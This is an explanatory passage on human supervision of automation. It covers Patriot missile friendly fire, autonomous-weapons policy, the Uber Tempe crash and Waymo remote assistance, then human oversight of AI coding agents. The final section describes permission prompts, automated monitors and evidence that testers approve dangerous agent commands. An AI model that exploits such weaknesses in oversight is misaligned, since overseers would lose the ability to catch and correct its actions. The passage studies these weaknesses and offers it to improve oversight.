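According to the British inquiry, the Army trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their exercises covered generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms. Hawley adds that the Army cut both training and crew experience after 1991, and that a later Army board criticised the emphasis on "rote drills". Soldiers trained to follow a fixed procedure had little preparation for doubting it, so automation bias was a predictable result.

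The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley concluded that a highly automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever formal authority the crew has. He also came to doubt that any training would be adequate, because supervision requires people to keep watch for long periods, which they do badly.

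The crews could distrust the system. Riggs's sources say that on the day after White's death, the battery involved saw fifteen ballistic missiles on its screen at once and had authority to fire, but held fire because its officers no longer believed the display. They had learned this distrust from a fatal mistake, and it would have been dangerous if the missiles had been real.

*Machine Failing* (2024) traces such accidents further back, to the way armed forces buy software. Contractors typically fix the requirements first and let soldiers try the product near the end, when changes are expensive. Hawley recalled testing an early Patriot interface so sensitive that an insect could have changed the settings by landing on it. The Army fielded it anyway because it had already spent the money. This explanation is persuasive for bad displays, but it doesn't account for the missing radio equipment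 or the Tornado's silent IFF.

### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, the US Air Force stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Hawley says this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because there is often no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands. By then Iraq had no more missiles to fire at the coalition.

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more oversight and control. It also judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, since crews had engaged all nine threatening missiles and none caused damage or casualties. Hawley agrees that crews need to question the system more, and the Army added exercises based on the 2003 incidents. But he reports that similar mistakes still occurred in later tests, particularly when events departed from the script. He also argues that an operator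 who insists on approving every shot could be overwhelmed in a *saturation attack*, in which an enemy fires more missiles at once than people can handle one by one.

Friendly fire in air defence still happens. In December 2024, a US Navy cruiser shot down an F/A-18 from the carrier it was escorting, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*.

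### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The US Department of Defense set out its policy in Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't ban autonomous weapons.

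The word "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. US officials have explained that the right level depends on the weapon, the place and the task, and that a person need not control each shot by hand. A commander can exercise judgement by deciding when and where to switch a weapon on. *Autonomous Weapons Systems Safety*, an article supporting the US position at the United Nations (UN), assigns the judgement to commanders as well as operators.

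The directive also requires that weapons be tested realistically and that trained operators be able to understand the controls and see what state the system is in. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts from this review supervised weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against fast or massed attacks. Patriot's automatic mode appears to fit this exemption, so the requirements for testing and clear controls address the errors of 2003 more directly than the senior review does.

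Hawley is sceptical of such wording. For about 20 years, automated air defences had been subject to a similar requirement for "positive human control", which nobody had clearly defined. In his experience, officials considered it met as long as a "warm body" was at the controls.

### "Meaningful human control"

Article 36, a British campaign group, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to rule out arrangements in which a person is present but has no real control over the weapon. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Human-controllable AI* that the phrase became central to UN discussions the following year, but that it still has no agreed definition and that the United States objects to it as subjective and vague.

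The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offered a definition in 2018. They started from a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, in which a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for control over a machine:

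- **Tracking**: the whole system, including its people, responds to the relevant moral reasons of those who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it.
- **Tracing**: at least one person involved in designing or using it understands what it can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for what it does.

The Tornado case fails the tracking condition even if a soldier authorised the shot. The coalition's commanders had an overwhelming reason not to shoot down an aircraft returning to its own base, but neither the classification rules nor the crew's procedures responded to that reason. A weapon that fires automatically could meet the condition if its designers and commanders restricted it to situations where it reliably identified the right targets.

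Tracing is harder in the F/A-18 case because the tactical director gave the decisive order but didn't grasp its effect. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding him for failing to abort the missile in flight, while US Central Command told The Washington Post that no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought a reprimand would have been unfair because the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. Responsibility could instead lie with whoever chose the training or combined automatic mode with standby launchers, if they understood the risk.

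The two conditions explain why pressing a button isn't enough for control, but an engineer can't use them to determine how much tracking is enough. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, propose conditions that are easier to examine. The operator must understand how the system selects targets and where it tends to go wrong, know enough about the situation, be able to question the machine's choice, and be able to abort the attack. The Patriot crews could abort but did not meet the other three conditions.

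### The argument over a treaty

Bode and Watts want a treaty that makes such conditions compulsory. They examined 28 air-defence systems and argue that armed forces have gradually accepted a very small role for the operator without ever openly deciding to. The armed forces of at least 89 countries use air defences. In January 2020 the crew of an Iranian Tor-M1 battery shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing all 176 people on board. According to an Iranian commander, the operator mistook it for a cruise missile, couldn't reach his superiors for permission, and had about ten seconds to decide.

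The strongest argument for a treaty concerns competition between armies. If one side's weapons fire in two seconds, an opponent that allows its operators thirty seconds to think may lose. Each side then has a reason to give its operators less time, even if both would prefer not to. A national directive can't solve this problem, because the government that issued it can loosen it whenever a rival moves ahead. A binding agreement could set a common limit before armies come to depend on faster weapons. It could also require training and information that governments might otherwise cut to save money.

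The best argument against a treaty is that its central rule would be either harmful or easy to evade. If the treaty required a person to approve every shot, it could leave cities and troops exposed to massed missile attacks. If it required only "meaningful" control, each government could claim that its own weapons complied. Inspectors would struggle to check compliance, because a crew can switch between Patriot's two modes in moments. Governments that obeyed might therefore be disadvantaged against those that cheated. Opponents add that the laws of war already forbid attacks on civilians with any weapon.

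The 2003 shootdowns give some support to the opponents. If a person did authorise the shot at the Tornado, it would have met a rule requiring human approval, and two men would still have died. Bode and Watts also chose their detailed cases because they ended in disaster, so these can't show how often crews keep adequate control. But the objection about missile defence applies only to a crude treaty. In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and limiting the rest by type of target, area, duration and supervision. Such rules could allow automatic missile defences. Some of the limits would still be hard to verify, and White's death shows that a weapon aimed only at missiles can kill a pilot.

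### The UN talks and US policy in 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. As of October 2026, they have not agreed on a new treaty. A group of government experts is assigned to draft elements of a possible agreement and report to the convention's review conference, due in November 2026. The group works by consensus, so a single government can block a result.

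The UN General Assembly votes by majority, and most of its members want to go further. In December 2024 it passed a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions. A similar resolution passed a year later with 164 votes in favour, but the United States and Russia voted against it. Neither resolution is binding. US policy still relies on national rules and existing law, and doesn't prohibit autonomous weapons as a class.

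If the review conference fails to agree on negotiations, supporters could write a treaty elsewhere without the consent of the major military powers, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. But the United States, Russia and China never joined either of those treaties, and their autonomous weapons are among those a new treaty would most need to cover.

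## Driverless cars and their human supervisors

The supervisor of a driverless car can sit in the driver's seat or in an office hundreds of miles away. A supervisor in the car has to watch the road for the whole journey and notice for herself when the computer makes a mistake, while a remote supervisor waits for a car to send a question and then answers it. Uber put supervisors in the driver's seats of its test cars in Arizona, where one of the cars killed a woman in 2018. Waymo uses remote supervisors for the robotaxis it runs in several American cities.

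### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the night of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo fitted with Uber's own sensors and computers was approaching at about 45 miles an hour. Uber required the operator, Rafaela Vasquez, to watch the road with her hands just above the wheel and her foot just above the brake, and to take over in an emergency.

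The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents in the United States, reconstructed what happened next in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

| Seconds before impact | The car's computer | The operator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
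| 5.2 | Classifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "unknown object", and predicts that she will stay still or move along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle, at first stationary, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
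| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, finds it too late to steer around her, and holds off braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and starts a plan to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Gives up control | Turns the wheel |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

The computer predicted an object's path from its type and its recent movement. Whenever it reclassified an object, it discarded the earlier positions. Herzberg walked across the road for more than four seconds, but the computer kept reclassifying her and discarding the positions that showed she was crossing. It could have predicted such a crossing if it had classified the person as a pedestrian throughout, but it never classified Herzberg as one.

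Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. During that second, the computer was supposed to check the hazard while the operator took over, but it didn't warn her that the second had begun. Afterwards, it would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision altogether, and not just to make it less severe.

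The engineers had also limited the computer's braking to 7 metres per second squared, and the rate at which it could increase to 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the brakes need 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the limit. The computer recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so even without the delay, the braking would still have been increasing when the car hit her.

### Whether she could have stopped

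An attentive operator would probably have had time to stop. At 20 metres per second, roughly the car's speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react travels 30 metres before braking. Tempe police estimated that the car could decelerate at about 9 metres per second squared on that road, which gives a braking distance of 20²/(2 × 9), or 22 metres. The operator would have needed about 52 metres to stop, and Herzberg was about 107 metres away when the radar first detected her.

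Police later drove the same car towards an officer standing near the edge of the road with a bicycle, and the driver could see her from much further away than that. The test driver had an easier task than Vasquez, because the car was moving at 5 miles an hour and the driver knew there was somebody to look for. But the NTSB found that nothing had blocked Vasquez's view.

She told investigators that she had been using the tablet on which operators reported problems, but its records showed no such activity. Her phone account had been streaming a television show for the whole trip, and Tempe police concluded that she was watching it, according to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian*. The inward-facing camera showed her looking down for 34 per cent of the 31.5 minutes the car was moving, including 23 times in the last three minutes. Earlier in the trip,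 she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road without incident.

The operator, who was watching television, had completed this route 73 times with the computer driving. The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, although not every complacent operator becomes that distracted.

### The company's part

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road, and the other recorded events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet, gave both jobs to the driver, and used the spare staff to put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

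Two operators can still miss a failure, since teams are prone to automation bias too. But a second operator would have taken over the record-keeping, and Vasquez might have found it harder to watch a show with a colleague beside her. Uber's camera could have served a similar purpose, but managers seldom checked the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Even so, in less than a year they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone rules, of whom they retrained nine and dismissed nine. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash, and she had received an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

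Uber had also set up the car so that Volvo's emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's computer was driving, because the two radar systems used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the crash, its system avoided Herzberg in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. Volvo assumed its sensors would work perfectly, so these results are probably optimistic. After the crash, the engineers changed the radar frequencies and set a priority between the two systems' braking commands, which suggests they could have done so earlier.

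The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed to the crash by assessing risk poorly, supervising its operators weakly and failing to deal with their complacency. It also listed Herzberg's crossing while impaired by drugs and Arizona's lax oversight of testing as contributing causes. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again, monitored their attention in real time, removed the one-second delay, and drove no faster than 25 miles an hour.

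Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that they had no basis for charging Uber. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Uber settled privately with members of Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

### How a robotaxi asks for help

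In *remote assistance*, a person somewhere else gives information or advice to a car that still drives itself. In *remote driving*, she steers and brakes it. Waymo compares its version of remote assistance to phoning a friend, in *Fleet response* (2024). Much of what the public knows about the details comes from letters that seven companies wrote to Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts in early 2026. They show that a request goes roughly like this:

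1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as an unusual road closure. It may stop or keep driving while it sends a question or a proposed plan.
2. Software assigns the request to an available agent. At Waymo, the agent must have passed a test for that type of request.
3. The agent looks at the scene. Motional gives its agents the car's outside cameras and sensors but not the ones in the cabin. Zoox also shows them what the car intends to do next.
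4. She answers a question, approves the plan or suggests another path. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean.
5. The car checks the advice against what its sensors detect, then follows it, delays or rejects it.

The companies insist that the vehicle makes the final decision. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) writes that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only when they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed following a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.

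Waymo's remote agents don't have to keep watch, which is the task Vasquez failed at. But the car has to recognise that it needs help. Uber's computer repeatedly changed its classification of Herzberg, but these changes didn't trigger it to slow down or alert anyone. A remote agent could hardly have saved Herzberg, because an answer takes "a matter of seconds", according to Waymo's letter, and the company doesn't use remote assistance to avoid collisions.

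Agents also help after a collision. When a Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent in Michigan called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had a fleet of about 3,000 cars and about 70 agents on duty at any time, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). That is about 43 cars for each agent. This ratio differs from the fan-out of an operator with a swarm of drones because Waymo's agents take requests from a common pool instead of each having their own group of cars, and because some cars are parked or charging at any moment.

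The ratio doesn't reveal how busy the agents are, because that depends on how often cars need an answer and how long each answer takes. Waymo's cars drive over 4 million miles a week. Seventy people on duty around the clock work 70 × 168 = 11,760 hours a week, which is one agent-hour for every 340 miles. If each answer takes 30 seconds, three different rates of requests would give very different workloads:

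| Miles driven for each request answered | Requests per agent per hour | Share of time busy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3.4 | 3% |
| 10 | 34 | 28% |
| 4 | 85 | 71% |

All three request rates are consistent with 70 agents and 3,000 cars. At the first rate, the agents would be idle nearly all the time. At the last, they would be about as busy as the missile controllers whose performance began to fall. Waymo doesn't publish its rate. It says only that requests per mile have fallen substantially and that the cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers.

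Waymo reports a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for agents in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those in the Philippines. A car moving at 25 miles an hour covers 1.7 metres in 150 milliseconds and 2.8 metres in 250. If an agent were steering the car, her command would also have to travel back, and the car would cover about 3.4 or 5.6 metres during the round trip. The extra tenth of a second each way hardly matters for an agent who takes several seconds to read and answer a question. But these delays are medians, so half of all messages take longer, and Waymo's letter gives no worst-case figure.

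### What Markey's investigation found

Markey's staff published their findings in March 2026 as *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. All seven companies had refused to disclose how often people intervene. They were more forthcoming about where their agents work and, in some cases, about latency:

| Company | Where agents work | Can they drive the vehicle? | One-way latency, in milliseconds |
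| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | No | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Michigan | No | 100–140; worst case 500 |
| Motional | Nevada | No | 300 from car to agent, 80 back |
| Nuro | United States | No | 200 |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Yes, at up to 10 miles an hour | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | Only a stopped car, at 2 miles an hour | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
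| Zoox | United States | No | Worst case 333 |

Markey's staff cited research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. They found no research or federal standard that identifies a dangerous delay for remote assistance, and concluded that each company was in effect setting its own limit.

They also criticised Waymo for being the only company with agents overseas. About half of its agents are in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. Waymo replied that it trains them in American road rules and gives the most complex work, such as responding to collisions, only to agents in the United States. A licence is a crude test of whether someone can answer a particular question about a road, but outsiders can't easily judge Waymo's training because the company won't release its operating manuals.

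The companies gave several reasons for withholding the number of interventions. Waymo called it a trade secret that would reveal its engineering progress to competitors, and said it wasn't material to how well the cars drive. May Mobility said that companies count interventions differently, so the figures could mislead. Aurora said only that the frequency varies. Tesla didn't address the question in its published letter. Motional said that unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90 per cent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now make up about 6 per cent. These percentages indicate what its agents do, but not whether they answer more or fewer requests than before.

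May Mobility's argument is reasonable, since one company might count a check for litter and another might not. A regulator could fix this with a common definition. Waymo's argument is weaker, because Markey had also asked what proportion of requests led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. That figure would exclude requests the cars resolved themselves.

The safety engineer Philip Koopman disputes the claim that the cars are always responsible for their own driving. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, he argues that a car isn't really in autonomous mode while it is asking a person for help. Whether a person's wrong answer can make the car do something dangerous matters more than whether "autonomous" is the right word. All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore unsafe advice.

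### The school bus in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped in Austin, Texas, to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its stop arms extended. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop. A Waymo car with nobody inside was coming the other way. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this sequence:

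1. The Waymo car stopped, before any other vehicle did.
2. Three cars travelling in the same direction as the bus passed it.
3. The Waymo car sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus.
5. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the car behind followed.

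Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's preliminary account doesn't explain why the agent gave the wrong answer. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months.

Markey's staff used the case to cast doubt on the companies' assurances, and it does show a gap in them. If an agent suggests a path, the car's sensors can detect a cyclist in the way. But when the car sends an agent a question about whether a bus has active signals, it does so because its own software is uncertain, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. The agent then has more control than "advice, not control" implies, even though she doesn't steer the car.

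The case lends less support to Markey's other concerns. His staff asked whether the agent held a US driving licence and whether delay had played a part. The agent was in Michigan, not the Philippines. The car was stationary, and the stop arms were still extended when it moved off, so a delay of a fraction of a second probably can't explain the mistake, although poor or outdated pictures might.

Waymo had been trying to fix the problem for months. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an inquiry in October 2025. Its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* records that the inquiry followed news coverage of a Waymo car passing a bus in Atlanta. In December, Waymo recalled 3,067 cars for a software update. In the January case, the car stopped, and it left only after a person told it that the signals weren't active. A software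 update can prevent that kind of failure only if it changes how the car responds to the person's answer.

Waymo could have a second agent confirm any "No" about a school bus, though two people looking at the same unclear picture may make the same mistake. It could also program the car to wait whenever its sensors suggest a stop arm might be out. That would sometimes hold up traffic for a minute behind a bus that wasn't loading anyone, which seems a minor drawback. Another Waymo car passed an Austin school bus on 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*.

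Five vehicles with human drivers also passed the bus on 12 January, so the human drivers weren't setting a high standard. Waymo says its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers over their first 127 million miles. Even if that is right, the figure covers the cars and their remote agents together, so it doesn't show whether the agents make the cars safer or less safe.

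### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power cut turned off traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm it is safe to go. In *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog. Cars waiting for answers added to the congestion. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) describes videos of several cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

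A backlog can build quickly even when the agents are normally far from busy. Suppose they can answer 100 requests a minute and usually receive 30. If a blackout raises the number to 120, the queue grows by 20 every minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and a new request takes six minutes to reach an agent. A surge this short would barely change the average workload for the week.

As with the drone swarm, one event had affected many vehicles at once. Unlike a Mars rover, a robotaxi that stops at a junction to wait for instructions may block a bus or an ambulance. Each blocked street can also create more unusual situations in which other robotaxis need instructions.

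Waymo told its cars to pull over and then brought them back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. The company also announced an update to give the cars more information about regional power cuts, so they could proceed more decisively. This should reduce the number of requests in the next blackout, but it won't necessarily help with an earthquake or a flood. At a hearing in January 2026, Waymo claimed that its data on stopped vehicles were confidential. It then released some of them in a filing to California's utilities commission, but said this didn't waive its confidentiality claim over the same kind of data in its quarterly reports.

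### Driving by remote control

Another limit of Waymo's approach is that a car may need someone at the scene to move it. At the scene of a shooting in Austin in early 2026, a police officer had to get into a Waymo car and drive it out of the way (Axios, *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators*, 2026). Waymo has a tool for moving a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 it had used the tool only in training.

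Tesla goes further and lets its remote staff take direct control of a car as a last resort, according to its letter. They can do so only if the car is stationary or moving at no more than 2 miles an hour, and the car prevents them from driving it faster than 10. Tesla argues that this lets them move a badly placed car at once, instead of waiting for a police officer or a Tesla employee to reach it.

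The speed limit makes delay less dangerous, just as a slow arm on the Moon overshoots less than a fast one. Tesla doesn't disclose its latency. If a signal's round trip takes 300 milliseconds, a car moves 1.3 metres in that time at 10 miles an hour and 6 metres at 45. If the remote driver also needs a second to react, the car travels another 4.5 metres at the lower speed, which is enough to hit a parked car or a fence.

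Tesla doesn't publish how often its staff take control of cars remotely, so nobody outside the company can work out how often remote driving leads to a collision. If five collisions had happened during remote driving, for example, the rate would be one in 100 takeovers if staff had taken control 500 times, but one in 10,000 if they had done so 50,000 times. Even the true rate would need careful interpretation, because remote drivers take over only when a car is already in difficulty. A fair comparison would be with what happens when a similar car waits for someone to arrive.

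### Rules for remote operators

The United States had no federal standards for remote assistance in March 2026, when Markey's staff issued their report and urged policymakers to set some before the companies expanded further. Companies must still report crashes to NHTSA, which can investigate defects, as it did with the school buses. NHTSA also allows Zoox to use remote assistance under a special exemption for its vehicles, with conditions on training and reporting. Waymo says it wants Congress to pass a national framework for driverless cars.

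Some companies follow a voluntary code. In 2023 an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, published a best practice that distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving and covers training. Waymo paid for an outside audit against it in 2025 and says it passed. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB had recommended a stricter approach, in which NHTSA would require companies to submit safety assessments before testing and would check that they had a plan for keeping their operators attentive.

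California regulates remote staff more directly. Its Department of Motor Vehicles sets training requirements for them, and Nuro says the department reviews Nuro's California-based agents and adds them to the company's permits. A state law passed in 2024 requires companies, from July 2026, to staff an emergency telephone line and equip each car so that police and firefighters beside it can talk to a remote operator. These rules would help an officer dealing with a stranded car, but they don't require companies to publish how often their agents intervene.

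Since 2021, German law has required driverless vehicles to have a "technical supervisor", a person who can switch the vehicle off remotely and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. A separate German regulation has allowed remote driving on public roads since December 2025, for a trial period of five years. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act, passed in 2024, will require a licensed operator to take responsibility for journeys with nobody in charge inside the car. The British government plans to bring the act fully into force in 2027.

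## People supervising AI software agents

In software, an *agent* is an AI model connected to tools that let it run programs, edit files and send messages as well as write text. Waymo uses the same word for the people who answer queries sent by its cars. A programmer can give a software agent a job and return an hour later to several hundred lines of code. She gives occasional instructions while the agent tries something, reads the result and corrects its work, so she is a supervisor in much the same sense as Sheridan's operators were.

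### The five functions at a keyboard

Suppose an online shop's checkout page takes six seconds to load, and a developer asks an agent to get it below two. Her work matches the supervisor's five functions fairly closely:

| Function | Removing a nut with NUT-OFF | Speeding up the page with an agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plan | Choose the nut and the force limit | Decide what counts as fast enough and what the agent mustn't touch |
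| Teach | Record positions and enter a program | Describe the job in ordinary language and supply tests |
| Monitor | Watch the camera picture and the program display | Read the agent's messages, commands and test results |
| Intervene | Press the stop button or take back the arm | Interrupt, correct the agent or write the code herself |
| Learn | Save a better force limit | Add a standing instruction for future jobs |

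Teaching has changed the most. The SUPERMAN operator could read every line the arm was going to execute, but a programming agent chooses its own steps and fills in whatever the request leaves out. If a developer asks it to speed up the checkout page, it might store prices overnight and then charge customers yesterday's price. She never said that prices had to be current, because she didn't think she needed to.

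People also supervise AI agents that do research. In September 2026, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's staff still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to pause or release a system.

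### Prompts, plans, reviews and monitors

Developers can supervise an agent in several ways. A *permission prompt* makes the agent stop before running a command and wait for a yes or no, which puts the developer in the loop. With *plan approval*, the agent describes how it intends to do the job, and the developer accepts or rejects the plan before the work begins.

A supervisor can also let the agent finish and then review the result. Programmers usually do this through a *pull request*, a set of proposed changes that colleagues can read and comment on before someone merges it into the main program. Finally, a supervisor can use an *automated monitor*, a program that reads the agent's actions as they happen and can block an action or alert a person. The monitor is often an AI model itself.

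These methods catch different mistakes. The developer could spot the overnight prices in a plan or a pull request, but probably not in a series of prompts about individual files. If the agent deleted the shop's order records, a review of the finished work would come too late to prevent it.

### How carefully people check

Permission prompts help only if people read them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's programming agent, approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of plans. Most prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. And a developer may reject a sound plan because she prefers another approach.

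To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm. Once in each session, the approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and 143 testers (13.6 per cent) refused it. About 17 per cent refused early in a session, but only about 5 per cent did after 50 or more prompts. This decline resembles the complacency in the earlier monitoring experiments. The testers had nothing of their own at stake, so developers working on their own code might be more careful. Anthropic published the result to support replacing most prompts with an automated check.

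Experienced users rely less on approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people who had used Claude Code for fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (the periods between the agent starting work and stopping), compared with 5 per cent for new users.

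Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving each step to intervening when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show that experienced users watch more closely. If a new user's turns last one minute and an experienced user's last two, the new user interrupts once every 20 minutes of the agent's work and the experienced user once every 22.

The agent can also stop on its own to ask a question, as a robotaxi does. On complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches, while people most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct a mistake.

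Human involvement was less common on more complex tasks. For agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, 87 per cent of actions on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on the most complex. An AI model classified the actions without access to any checks that the companies carried out later.

### Leaving an agent alone for longer

METR, a research group that tests AI models, introduced the *50% time horizon* in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. It is related to neglect time, which is how long a machine can work acceptably without attention. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 89 days since 2024.

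| Model | Released | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 70 minutes |

The first two rows are METR's January 2026 estimates. The others come from Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which took them from METR's data file after METR corrected an error in March.

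A supervisor who gives 12-hour tasks to Opus 4.6 should expect about half of them to fail, and she has to find out which ones did. For an 80 per cent success rate, she has to keep to tasks of about 70 minutes. The 80 per cent limit grew much less between the two Claude models than the 50 per cent limit did, although both estimates are very uncertain. The 12-hour figure could be anywhere from about 5 to 61 hours.

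METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can act alone, so none of these figures is a neglect time. Agents typically finish the tasks several times faster than people. The tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and, in most cases, automatic scoring. METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and it considers any result above 16 hours unreliable. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's figure of "at least" 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, a newer model, so the figure is best taken as a lower limit.

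In practice, people leave agents alone for much less time. Anthropic found that the median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. The longest turns, about one in a thousand, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. Both kinds of measurement show a trend towards longer neglect times, but the typical user's neglect time hardly changed.

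Longer jobs let one person supervise more agents only if checking time grows more slowly than working time. Suppose an agent works for 30 minutes and its result takes 15 minutes to check. By the original fan-out formula, a developer can supervise 30/15 + 1 = 3 agents. If both times quadruple, the formula still gives 120/60 + 1 = 3.

A growing share of OpenAI researchers run four or more agents at once, according to Gear Live (2026). But more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. Fortune reports those hours as the time the agents worked, while eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* reports them as the time a person would have needed. If eWeek is right, the agents may have needed help within an hour or two of starting.

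### More code than people could review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company did not limit spending on AI tools. The average active developer produced 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many.

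AI may not have caused all of that increase. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46, but the exact size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt it. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers weren't simply splitting their work into smaller pieces.

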